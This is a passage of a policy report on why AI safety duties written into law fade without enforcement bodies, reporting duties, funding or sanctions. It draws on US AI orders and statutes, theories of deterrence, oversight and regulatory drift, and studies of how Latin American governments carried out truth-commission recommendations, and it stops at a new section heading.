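# Why AI safety commitments in law weaken without enforcement bodies, reporting duties or funding

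## What a commitment in law needs in order to be carried out

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws are meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of them place duties on somebody. For example, a company must test a model before releasing it, or a government department must publish a list of the AI systems it runs. A statutory commitment is a duty, target or promise that a legislature has written into an act, and many now concern AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of US state AI laws that rises from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Newer statutes, such as California's SB 53, deal with the companies that train the largest models.

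The implementation gap is the difference between what a law or official recommendation requires and what people do. Its size depends partly on politics and partly on drafting. The effect of drafting is easiest to see in a very short law.

### What one line of law leaves open

If a legislature passed only the sentence "developers shall take reasonable measures to prevent catastrophic harm", the duty would be binding, but a company lawyer advising on it or an official enforcing it would find little guidance in the text.

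"Developers" could mean the handful of companies that train the largest models, or every student who adapts a free one. Drafters can settle this with a number. California counts a company as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce defined something better, as the line-by-line tracker of the order kept by Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, records. (An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law, but a later president can withdraw it alone.)

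If a law doesn't name the bodies it binds, they may not know they have a duty. A 2019 order required federal agencies with "regulatory authorities" to publish plans for regulating AI, but neither the order nor the White House guidance that followed listed the agencies. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho asked a member of the responsible committee which agencies the order covered, got no answer, and drew up their own list of 41.

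The one-line duty also doesn't require any particular document or test, or set a date. Lawrence and colleagues sort legal requirements into three kinds: time-boxed requirements have a deadline, open-ended ones require a definite action but set no date for it, and ongoing ones have neither a deadline nor a concrete product. "Take reasonable measures" is ongoing. There is a case for drafting it that way, since test methods for AI go out of date quickly and courts can define "reasonable" over years of judgments. The drawback is that a developer is never clearly late.

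The one-line duty also has no enforcement body, reporting duty, funding or sanction to support it once it is in force. An enforcement body is a public body with the legal power to investigate and act on breaches of a law. A reporting duty obliges someone to tell a named recipient, by a set date, what they have done under the law. Funding is the money for the work, from a government budget or a levy on the companies concerned. A sanction is the legal consequence of a breach, such as a fine, a court order or loss of a licence.

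With the missing details filled in, the commitment might require any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to send the national AI safety office a written account, by 31 March each year, of the catastrophic risks it tested for and what it did about them. The office could demand documents and run its own tests. A levy on the same companies would pay the office's staff, and a court could fine any company that filed late or falsely. Because the deadline is fixed, the office would know on 1 April which companies had not filed.

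*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international rules along three dimensions: obligation (whether the rule binds), precision (how exactly it defines the conduct) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). A rule can be strong on one and weak on another. The one-line duty is fully binding, but it has little precision and does not expressly give any third party authority to interpret or apply it.

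### When one part is missing

A statute can set a large fine but give nobody the power to seek it. It can also create an office with wide powers but no right to regular reports, so the office learns of a breach from a newspaper or after an accident. A related problem arises when checks are done in secret and outsiders don't learn the results. A Tech Policy Press commentary, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order puts the most important judgments about powerful AI systems inside an intelligence agency, where they are classified. Outside experts and courts then have little to review.

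Funding is the part that drafters most easily leave for later. US federal agencies were instructed to appoint Chief AI Officers and publish compliance plans, but Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found uneven appointments, few public plans and budget requests too small for the work, according to FedScoop. Many provisions of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, a policy document rather than a statute, lacked a source of funds as well as clear timelines and responsible agencies, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*.

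A deadline is also weaker if nothing happens when it passes. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on a federal scheme for reviewing new models, makes this criticism of the order governing the scheme. The order allows a review of "up to thirty days", and the commentary asks what happens on day thirty-one.

Some legislatures leave these gaps on purpose. A framework law sets goals and institutions and leaves the detailed measures to later decisions, which is sensible if those decisions are made. Gaikwad and colleagues propose asking, for each commitment, who must act, by when, and which later statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause will create the enforceable right or duty. In North Carolina, their main case, the state's 2026 AI roadmap gives every recommendation an owner and a date, but the means for residents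 to challenge the state's AI-assisted decisions and have them corrected were still only advisory.

A duty that an agency owes to its superiors is different from a right that an affected person can enforce. A North Carolina document directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, and also states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to send a notice, its superiors may object, but the person who should have received it cannot use the document to take the agency to court.

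### Four ways a commitment can fail

Suppose a country has ten frontier developers, and a law requires each of them to send a yearly test report to a new safety office. The law could fail in four different ways.

If the ministry never sets up the office, companies still have nowhere to send their reports three years later, and the commitment is unimplemented. If the office opens on time but only six companies send full reports, while two send a page of generalities and two send nothing, the commitment is implemented unevenly.

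A gradual decline in enforcement is harder to spot, because the text of the law stays the same and the number of reports may too. In the first year, inspectors might read each report and question the engineers who wrote it. By the fifth year, half the inspectors might have left without being replaced, and those who remain might file the reports unread.

Formal weakening happens in public. A parliament might postpone the first reports by two years, then raise the computing threshold so that the law covers three companies instead of ten. A small real example is the American federal rules on the government's own use of AI, though these were set by memorandum, not statute. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, a 2024 memorandum required agencies to give people notice and a chance to opt out. Its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept inventories, appeals and human oversight.

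A count of who has complied on a given day can reveal the first two failures, but detecting fading requires repeated counts that cover inspections as well as paperwork. Formal weakening can even make the figures look better. If parliament excuses seven of the ten companies and the other three comply, the figures show full compliance.

### Laws that bind governments and laws that bind companies

Much of the evidence on implementation comes from laws that bind the state, such as a reparations act that obliges a government to pay victims or a federal AI mandate that obliges a department to publish information. Most AI safety duties fall on companies, so lessons from those laws may not apply to them.

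When a government breaks its own law, the body that would normally enforce the law is closely connected to the one that broke it. A fine would only move public money from one account to another, so pressure has to come from courts, auditors, the opposition or the victims. A company faces an outside enforcer, and a fine costs its owners money. Nobody gets paid under a reparations law that has no budget, whereas a developer pays for its own safety tests and public money is needed mainly to check them. But companies know far more about their models than officials do, a problem that Lawrence and colleagues call extreme, and they have their own reasons to lobby against a rule or challenge it in court.

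Nearly every law that places duties on companies also places duties on an agency. The 2023 executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require AI companies to report their safety tests. If the Secretary had done nothing, the companies would have had no duty to report under that clause. Evidence about governments that neglect their own duties therefore bears directly on whether the office responsible for an AI safety law opens, hires people and uses its powers. It is much less useful for predicting how a company will behave once a working office is supervising it.

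Transitional justice, the set of measures by which a society deals with past mass abuses, has an unusually long record of such neglect. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion of truth, justice, reparation* (2017) describes victims as typically among the most marginal people in a society. The measures promise them a great deal, including truth commissions, prosecutions, reparations, and institutional reform that offers some assurance the abuses will not happen again. Governments often make these promises under pressure, at the end of a war or a dictatorship, and lose interest when the pressure lifts.

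Governments seldom openly reject a commitment they don't want to carry out. In 2007, Uganda's government signed an agreement on accountability with the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel movement, and donors paid for work on the policy that was to follow. More than ten years later, the policy had still not become law. Macdonald (2019), in *'Somehow This Whole Process Became so Artificial'*, draws on 121 interviews and uses the term "calculated stasis" to describe how the government kept the subject on the agenda but stalled, so that it never had to reject the policy.

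The comparison with AI is loose. The people an AI safety law protects are not marginal as a group, but they are scattered, and most would never learn that a neglected inspection had put them at risk. Gaikwad and colleagues note that diffuse harms rarely produce organised parties. Many transitional-justice programmes also ran in poor countries just out of war, with weak courts and foreign donors, and a failure there may be due more to those conditions than to the wording of any act.

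### How researchers measure implementation

The usual way to check whether a law has been carried out is to split it into separate instructions and mark each one as done, partly done or not done. Lawrence and colleagues did this for two executive orders and one statute on AI, listing each line under which a federal body "shall publish" or "shall review" something. In late 2022 they searched the public record for evidence that the body had done so. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

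Measures of whether commitments are carried out depend on how finely the commitments are divided. The Beyond Words database covers 960 recommendations by 13 Latin American truth commissions, as *The implementation of truth commission recommendations* explains. Because a single recommendation often asks a state to do several things, *Case Studies of Implementation* (2022) splits them into 1,512 "action items" and codes those. If a government does four of the five things in one recommendation, it has partly completed one item when the recommendation is counted whole, or fully completed four of five items when it is split. Under either method, each item usually counts the same, so opening a website counts as much as prosecuting a general.

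The middle code can cover very different situations. Stanford HAI split the 2023 order into 150 requirements, and its tracker used "in progress" for work that was half finished, work whose extent was unclear, and duties with no end point. The tracker had separate columns for the White House's view, the responsible agency's view and what outsiders could verify. It listed the duty to make AI companies report as "implemented" in the White House column but "in progress" in the outside column, partly because the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

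The tracker deliberately called its lowest grade "not verifiably implemented". By the 90-day mark, the White House had claimed that 21 requirements with deadlines were complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 as complete and eight as in progress, and found no independent evidence for the other two. One of those two required the Department of Transportation to set up a working group on AI. The department may well have done so, but outsiders could not tell. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* found no independent evidence for nine of 69 requirements. Some secrecy is legitimate, since publishing an assessment of how AI could damage a power grid might help an attacker.

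These unknowns can make a result very imprecise. Lawrence and colleagues could not confirm 26 of their 45 requirements either way, so the true share that agencies had carried out could lie anywhere in a range 58 percentage points wide. Their headline finding, "fewer than 40 per cent verified", describes only what the public record confirms, and does not show that agencies ignored more than 60 per cent of the requirements.

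A duty to publish is the exception, because if the law requires an agency to post a document and a thorough search finds none, its absence is good evidence of a breach. But when federal agencies had to post inventories of their AI uses, neither the order nor the guidance settled whether an agency with no AI had to post an empty one, so a missing inventory might not be a breach.

Counting a commitment as done once a document is published can also mislead. The Department of Energy published its plan for regulating AI on the official template with "None" in every section, and Lawrence and colleagues counted it among the five of 41 agencies that had published plans. Symbolic compliance means adopting documents that look like compliance without changing the conduct a law is aimed at, and it can't be detected by counting documents. Nor does a high count show that strict clauses led agencies to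 publish, because legislatures tend to pass strict clauses where the will to act is already strong (the selection problem).

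## Theory: why unenforced duties fade

A legal duty can lose its force even if everyone involved is honest. Since the late 1960s, economists and political scientists have proposed several reasons, mostly while studying inflation, crime and American federal agencies. Some of their theories explain why a government goes back on a promise, and others why a company breaks a rule or why nobody notices. A few imply that enforcement matters less than it seems to.

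### Promises that become costly to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose a country is better off if nobody builds there, and the government announces that it will never pay for levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can guess that the government will protect the plain once enough families live there, so they build, and the army's engineers then construct the levees.

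Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best at the start is no longer best later, because the people it was meant to influence have already acted.

Kydland and Prescott show this with two periods. The government chooses a policy π₁ and later a policy π₂. People make a decision x₁ and later a decision x₂, and S measures how well society does overall. The early decision depends partly on the later policy that people expect, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). The later decision depends on everything before it, so x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). When the second period arrives, x₁ is already in the past, and the government picks the π₂ at which

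∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term is how the expected later policy affects early behaviour. On the flood plain, it stands for the houses that people would never have built. The two calculations give the same answer only if the term is zero, which happens when people ignore the future or when their early decisions don't affect society.

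An AI safety deadline could also weaken if developers expect the government to extend it. Suppose that from next January, developers may only offer models that have passed an outside safety test. By December, three of the five developers have no test ready, and hospitals and banks already depend on their models. Enforcing the deadline would hurt those customers immediately, so the government grants another year. The three developers were unready because they expected the extension and had little reason to prepare.

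Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem can arise even when policymakers weigh the whole future at every step. It arises because nothing makes later policymakers count the effect that expectations about them had on earlier decisions. It can also arise without an election or lobbying, since the model assumes that everyone agrees on the goal throughout.

Governments do keep some promises of this kind. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but few people would seriously propose cancelling patents, because they judge patent law by its effect on future inventors. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem there. But a statute only helps if it is harder to change than an ordinary policy, and a parliament that can postpone a deadline by a simple majority is still tempted to break its promise. If the theory is right, postponements should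 cluster shortly before deadlines and in fields where many companies are not ready. If deadlines hold even when most companies have missed them, that would be evidence against the theory.

### What a breach costs a company

Even if the government keeps its word, a company may find it cheaper to break the law. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that first appeared in 1968, treats an offence as an ordinary choice. A person commits it if the expected benefit is greater than the benefit of spending the same time and money on something else. If Y is the income from the offence, f the penalty in money, p the chance of conviction and U the satisfaction that a given income brings, the expected value of the offence is

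p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a company that cares only about its average profit, this becomes a simple comparison. Let c be the yearly cost of complying, n the number of violations, and R the business that the company would lose if the breach came out. The company complies if

c < p × (n × f + R).

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns that much in about seventeen and a half hours, and a company with a hundred times the revenue earns it in about ten and a half minutes.

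Revenue gives a sense of scale, but a company's decision whether to comply depends on the cost of complying. Suppose that cost is $3 million a year, enough for about ten engineers and lawyers. The table shows the expected cost of a breach under different assumptions. Apart from the $1 million maximum, its figures are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Chance of being caught and fined | One violation | Forty violations | One violation and $50 million of lost business |
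|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $400,000 | $510,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $4 million | $5.1 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $20 million | $25.5 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $40 million | $51 million |

If a company commits one violation and loses no business, breaking the law saves it money even if it is sure to be caught. With forty violations, complying saves money at a 10 per cent chance of detection, but not at 1 per cent. The financial incentive to comply therefore depends largely on whether a court would count a year of missed duties as one violation or forty.

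Damage to a company's reputation can deter it just as fines for extra violations can. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, a single violation becomes unprofitable if being caught would lose the company more than $29 million of business, or about three weeks' revenue. At a 1 per cent chance, the figure is $299 million, well over half a year's revenue. The formula uses one probability for both the fine and the publicity, which is a simplification because a newspaper might expose a company that the state never sues.

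The size of the fine needed also depends on the duty. Filing a report on time costs little, so a modest fine may be enough. But if a company earned all its revenue from one product, delaying that product's release by a week would cost it about $9.6 million in sales, and a $1 million fine would not be enough to make it wait.

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, a 50 per cent chance of losing $2 million is as bad as a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 million. Catching people costs money, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy towards such offenders would be to catch very few and punish them very heavily. A statute that caps the fine rules out that policy. Detection may also deter more than severity does. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in US states, which usually found that the chance of conviction had a larger deterrent effect than the size of the punishment,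 though companies may respond differently.

Detecting violations takes money, and legislatures have sometimes provided very little. According to a footnote in Becker's paper, the thirteen US states with fair-employment laws spent almost $2 million in total enforcing them in 1959, or about $150,000 per state.

Under deterrence theory, compliance should rise and fall with inspections and penalties. If companies kept complying at the same rate after inspections stopped, or if many complied when a breach was clearly cheaper, something other than deterrence would have to explain it.

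### Police patrols and fire alarms

The chance of detecting a breach depends on who is looking for it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems itself by sampling an agency's work, reading its documents and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency is doing, complain and seek a remedy. It then steps in when someone complains.

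McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress, which critics had accused of neglecting oversight, had sensibly chosen alarms over patrols. Patrols spend time on agencies that are behaving well, whereas alarms direct politicians to problems that voters already care about.

Scholars still disagree about how well either method works. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two camps. One expects officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up, while the other trusts oversight to prevent this. *Congress in the Administrative State*, a law review article, agrees with the second camp that oversight has a significant effect, but argues that Congress is badly organised to provide it. According to Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office*, Congress has largely given up routine patrols as the parties have polarised.

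Oversight that relies on complaints works only if someone notices the violation. A trucking company knows when an agency refuses it a licence, and it has good reason to complain. But if a developer skips a test for whether its model could help someone make a weapon, customers see no difference. The person most likely to report it is an employee, who may lose their job for doing so. Routine inspections are also difficult if the inspector doesn't know which tests the company claims to have run, because the inspector then has to work out what to check from scratch.

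A reporting duty helps with both. If the developer must file a list of its tests, an inspector can pick three and ask for the data, and an engineer who knows that one of the tests never took place can point to a specific false statement. With a fixed due date, the chance of catching a missing report is close to 100 per cent, but the chance of catching a false one may still be very low. A reporting duty without inspection therefore deters developers from failing to file much more than it deters them from filing false reports. Randomised trials of inspection are one way to measure the difference.

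If complaints are a poor guide to hidden harms, inspectors who choose companies at random should find many breaches that nobody had complained about. If they find hardly any, the case for inspecting companies without waiting for complaints is weak.

### Later legislatures and independent agencies

Suppose a parliament passes a strict AI safety law with 60 votes out of 100, and after the next election only 45 members support it. The people who control the law no longer share the aims of those who passed it, which political scientists call coalitional drift. They can weaken the law without changing its text, for example by halving the safety office's budget or leaving its top post vacant.

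Bureaucratic drift comes from the agency instead. Its officials may prefer a softer or stricter policy than the legislature wanted, and they know more about the subject than the politicians who supervise them. Some scholars distinguish this from slack, in which officials agree with the policy but put too little work into it. Fading effort looks more like slack than drift from outside the agency.

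In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislatures can limit drift through procedure. A law can require the agency to consult certain groups, publish its evidence or place the burden of proof on one side. The groups the original majority wanted to protect then keep their influence after that majority has gone.

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that protecting against one kind of drift can increase the other. The 60 members could give the safety office a head with a ten-year term and an income from a levy on developers. The later parliament would then find the office hard to weaken, but the original 60 would also find it hard to correct a head who turned out to be lenient. How independent an enforcement body should be therefore depends on whether its founders have more to fear from their successors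 or from the officials they appoint.

A law can also drift while everyone's aims stay fixed, because circumstances change. The abstract of a talk at Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* describes how the consequences of a fixed statute can change over time. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations could drift this way. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing, the law will miss some of the models its drafters had in mind. The speaker's formal model suggests that delegation can help, since an agency with some autonomy can adjust a rule faster than a divided legislature can.

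Drift theory implies that enforcement should weaken after a change of legislative majority, and should weaken more at agencies that depend on a yearly budget vote than at agencies with their own income. If enforcement declined equally at both, that would count against the idea that legislatures can protect a law through its design.

### When public attention moves on

A majority can also lose interest while it stays in power. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that Americans rarely pay close attention to any domestic problem for long. His account of this cycle, reprinted in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), begins with experts worrying about a problem that most people ignore. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and politicians promise to solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices from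 many of them. Some get discouraged, others avoid the subject or grow bored, and eventually a newer problem draws their attention.

Downs thought this was most likely to happen to problems that hurt only a minority (usually less than 15 per cent of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting in themselves. AI safety fits this description only in part. The benefits of AI are widespread and the companies are powerful, but a catastrophe could affect everyone, and news about dangerous AI is usually exciting.

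He was also hopeful about institutions. Agencies that governments create during the alarm "almost always persist", he wrote, and often have some effect after attention declines. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's government had set up to fight poverty. But Congress replaced the office with another agency in 1975 and abolished the replacement in 1981, although some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start, survived elsewhere.

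*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the argument on a larger scale, counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In environmental policy, 67 per cent of all activity took place in the 1970s. These peaks came during or just after the peak of public concern, and activity then declined but stayed above its old level. In five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

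That figure needs some caution. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, but it isn't among the five, and in Peters and Hogwood's data its average activity in the decades after the peak was about the same as before. Reorganisation is also a poor measure of enforcement, because an agency can get a new name and lose half its inspectors in the same year. Much of the later activity replaced existing bodies. In commerce, replacements accounted for 76 per cent of the changes in the 1940s, up from 38 per cent in the 1930s.

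Downs left it unclear whether the public loses interest before or after the government acts. Peters and Hogwood's more useful point for drafting is that if the law has already created an agency when interest fades, its staff have jobs to protect and its clients have benefits to lose, so they go on defending the programme when nobody else is thinking about it.

An example invented for this report shows what a guaranteed budget could add. A new safety office carries out 100 inspections in its first year. Public attention then falls by 30 per cent a year and the number of inspections falls with it, to 70, 49, 34 and so on, until the office carries out four in the tenth year. A second office begins in the same way, but its statute funds at least 40 inspections a year. Its inspections fall to 70 and then 49, and stay at 40 from the fourth year. Over ten years the first office carries out about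 324 inspections and the second 499.

The gap between the two offices is widest in the tenth year. If there are 200 tests and reports to check that year, the chance that an inspector looks at any one of them is 2 per cent at the first office and 20 per cent at the second. If a company could save $3 million by cheating, and an inspection always uncovered it, the company's total loss on discovery would have to exceed $150 million under the first office and $15 million under the second to deter it. Real attention changes less smoothly than this and would probably jump after an accident, when the second office would have trained staff to build on. The second office's minimum lasts only as long as later legislatures leave it in place.

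If public attention drives enforcement, inspections should fall when news coverage does. An agency that kept up its inspections through years of public indifference, without a protected budget, would be a counterexample.

### Compliance on paper

A company under a vague duty can also comply symbolically. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that the American civil rights laws of the 1960s were weakly enforced and left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers therefore created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

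Deterrence theory explains the same behaviour more simply. Suppose a company would spend $200,000 to write and publish a safety policy and $3 million a year to follow it. A regulator will almost certainly notice a missing policy, so a $1 million fine makes publishing one worthwhile. But if anyone has only a 2 per cent chance of discovering that the engineers ignore the policy, the same fine has an expected cost of $20,000, far less than the cost of following it.

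The two accounts differ about motives, since Edelman's doesn't require anyone to be cynical. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in a grievance procedure that does little for the people who use it. Symbolic structures can also gain substance over time, as when a compliance officer hired for show starts to argue for real changes.

Both accounts imply that the number of policies will grow faster than companies' conduct improves, and copying between companies should make the policies more alike. The sceptical view would be wrong if companies that adopted a policy then behaved measurably better than similar companies without one.

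### Theories that put less weight on enforcement

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that threats are mostly irrelevant to whether states comply with treaties, because states generally mean to keep their agreements. They attributed most failures to ambiguous text, a lack of staff or money, or the time that change takes. They recommended clearer rules, regular reporting, technical help and ways to settle disputes, and considered sanctions too burdensome to use often.

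George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They argued that enforcement matters more when an agreement requires real sacrifice. High compliance rates alone therefore can't settle whether treaties need enforcement.

The Chayes account clearly fits public agencies. Threats would not have made an agency comply if it couldn't tell whether the 2019 AI order covered it. The account fits companies less well, since one that can train a frontier model can probably afford to publish a report. But ambiguity affects companies too, because experts disagree about what an adequate safety test is. If the theory is right, guidance and money should raise compliance even when penalties stay the same. Persistent breaches by rich organisations with clear duties would be hard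 to explain under the theory.

Other scholars, including the legal theorists Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams, think a law can have an "expressive" effect, changing behaviour by changing what people regard as normal. Smokers often obey a restaurant ban when no inspector is present, partly because other diners now feel entitled to object. Similarly, an engineer who wants to delay a release may find it easier to persuade colleagues if the law supports her position. Becker's model allows for something like this, because "law-abidingness" can reduce offences separately from the chance and size of punishment.

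If companies obey a law because it sets a norm, compliance should rise as soon as the law passes and continue if enforcement lapses. The early rise is weak evidence of a norm, because companies may also comply early if they expect inspectors later. Compliance after inspections end is a better test, because a collapse would show that the norm was not supporting it.

Some laws last because they create supporters. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several American reforms after they became law. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, and later Congresses restored a good number of them. Airline deregulation survived, partly because it changed the industry so much that no coalition could restore the old system. An AI safety law might gain supporters among firms that sell audits, or among developers that have already paid for compliance and don't want cheaper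 rivals to escape it. Patashnik's argument would be weaker if duties with organised beneficiaries disappeared as often as duties without them.

The remaining objection is that enforcement bodies can themselves fail. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI safety office might depend on the companies it inspects for technical knowledge, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Such an office could be worse than none if it reassured the public by approving tests it had barely reviewed. A legislature can also underfund an office, giving it wide powers but only a few employees. If industry influence and underfunding are common, creating an enforcement body should make little difference on average, and any benefit should be limited to bodies with secure funds and some independence from the industry. A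 clear improvement even among poorly funded bodies would suggest that critics have overstated the problem.

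## Statistical comparisons across countries

Researchers can test whether enforcement bodies make a difference by comparing many countries that made similar commitments and seeing whether those with stronger arrangements kept them more often. They have done this for truth commissions, peace agreements, human rights institutions and limits on government borrowing. These commitments mostly bind governments, not companies.

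### What happened to 960 recommendations

*The implementation of truth commission recommendations* describes the Beyond Words database, which covers 13 Latin American truth commissions dating from 1983 to 2012. Coders graded whether governments had carried out each recommendation in full, in part or not at all. They also answered yes-or-no questions about its content, such as whether it called for a new law, a change to the constitution, reform of the police or courts, reparations, or a body to follow up the commission's report. One recommendation could get several yeses.

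A truth commission's recommendations are usually only advice. In *Can Colombia be a model for the post truth commission period?*, Adriana Rudling, who worked on the database, names El Salvador and Liberia as notable exceptions that made implementation mandatory. Liberia is not in the database, so in most of the 960 cases, a government that ignored the recommendation broke no law. The database measures how often governments follow official advice, and they may comply with statutory duties more or less often.

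Rudling reports that governments acted on a majority of the recommendations, at least in part. They could have carried out all of these in full, or taken one step on each and stopped. She adds that three quarters of the recommendations aimed to strengthen laws and institutions rather than repair harm to particular victims. This matters for her argument that truth commissions can change how a state works as well as record its past.

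The result contradicts the view of Priscilla Hayner, a leading expert on truth commissions, who wrote in 2011 of their "weak record of implementation". *A Cross-National Analysis of Implementation* (2022) calls her conclusion impressionistic, because she drew it from a selection of 25 commissions without a systematic count. Hayner herself wrote that nobody had yet analysed how many of the thousands of recommendations governments had carried out, according to *Beyond Words*, a summary by CMI, the Norwegian research institute behind the project. Both views could be correct, since Hayner looked at commissions around the world and Latin America may have done better than other regions.

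### Long lists and past abuses

Wiebelhaus-Brahm, Wright, Centeno Martín and colleagues studied the recommendations of 11 of the commissions to find out which kinds of recommendation governments carry out. They used multilevel ordered logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a recommendation changes its chance of a higher grade. The regression is "ordered" because it ranks partial implementation between none and full, and "multilevel" because it allows for recommendations from the same commission to succeed or fail together, for instance when they all went to the same hostile president.

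Governments complied less when a commission had issued many recommendations. Argentina's commission made four in 1984, whereas the average in the database is about 74, and CMI notes that the lists have grown longer over time. A long list may divide a government's attention, contain more unrealistic items, or come from a commission that started late. *Temporal Patterns in Latin American Truth Commission Recommendation Formulation and Implementation* found that commissions starting five or more years after a change of regime recommended more reparations, and that governments carried these out less regularly. It does not determine whether the number of proposals overwhelmed governments or the pressure to act had faded by then.

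Recommendations about past abuses did worse than recommendations about the future, and recommendations for legal reform did better than others. But a government completes a recommendation for a new law by passing the law, and the grade does not show whether anyone then applied it, which makes the second result less encouraging for statutory commitments.

Neither the strength of civil society nor the way the old regime left power was statistically significantly associated with truth commissions' success, although scholars often expect both to matter. Chance could easily have produced the pattern in the data. But the analysis had only 11 commissions to compare. If six worked in countries with strong civil societies and five in countries with weak ones, the difference between the two groups would have to be very large to stand out. The finding on long lists also rests on 11 commissions, so it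 deserves some caution even though it was significant.

### How quickly governments act

Grading truth commissions on a fixed date is unfair to recent ones, whose recommendations have had less time to become policy. *Explaining the Timeliness of Implementation of Truth Commission Recommendations* deals with this through survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. The researchers measured how long governments took to enact each of nearly 700 recommendations from ten commissions.

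Suppose a commission makes 100 recommendations, and the government enacts 20 in the first year, 16 in the second and 13 in the third. Each year it enacts about a fifth of those still outstanding, so its pace is steady even though the yearly number falls. If it enacted 20, then 8, then 3, the share would fall from 20 per cent to 10 and then to about 4, which would suggest that it was losing interest. A recommendation still outstanding when the study ends counts as "not enacted so far", and the method uses the years it has waited without assuming that it will never be enacted.

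Governments acted faster in wealthier countries and when the commission had started immediately after a change of regime. They also acted faster where one side had won the preceding struggle outright. This last result is hard to reconcile with the regression, in which the type of transition didn't matter. The two analyses measure different things, speed and final grade, and use slightly different sets of commissions, but with so few commissions either result could also be due to chance. In both analyses, recommendations about the past do worse, though this is weaker evidence than two separate studies would provide because both use the same database.

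Recommendations also moved faster when a commission was created by executive order, although a commission created by statute might be expected to carry more weight. A president who creates a commission presumably wants one, and may still be in office when it reports.

### When political will explains the result

That president illustrates the selection problem, in which political will produces the good results that a strong clause seems to produce.

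In a hypothetical example, 100 countries promise to inspect their AI laboratories every year. In 50 of them the government cares about the promise, and 80 per cent of these governments keep it regardless of the law. In the other 50 the government is lukewarm, and only 30 per cent keep it. Enforcement clauses have no effect in this example, but governments that care still pass them more often, in 40 countries out of 50, compared with 10 out of 50 for lukewarm governments.

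| | Countries with a strong clause | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Government cares | 40, of which 32 keep the promise | 10, of which 8 keep the promise |
| Government is lukewarm | 10, of which 3 keep the promise | 40, of which 12 keep the promise |
| All countries | 35 out of 50 (70%) | 20 out of 50 (40%) |

The clause appears to raise compliance by 30 percentage points, although it had no effect. A researcher who knew which governments cared could compare them row by row and find no difference in compliance.

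Researchers cannot measure political will directly, but they can adjust for things that tend to accompany it, such as wealth or democracy. They can also compare the same country at different times, which removes the effect of anything about the country that stays constant. Or they can look for an "instrument", something that leads countries to strengthen enforcement and affects compliance only through that enforcement.

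Good instruments are rare. *The design of national human rights institutions*, for example, found stronger institutions in countries that received more American aid or had to satisfy the European Union's conditions for membership. Outside pressure of this kind can produce a strong institution in a country whose own government doesn't want one, which makes it a possible instrument. But a country hoping to join the EU also has to reform its courts and police, and those reforms may explain part of any later improvement in its human rights record.

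### Peace agreements with built-in checks

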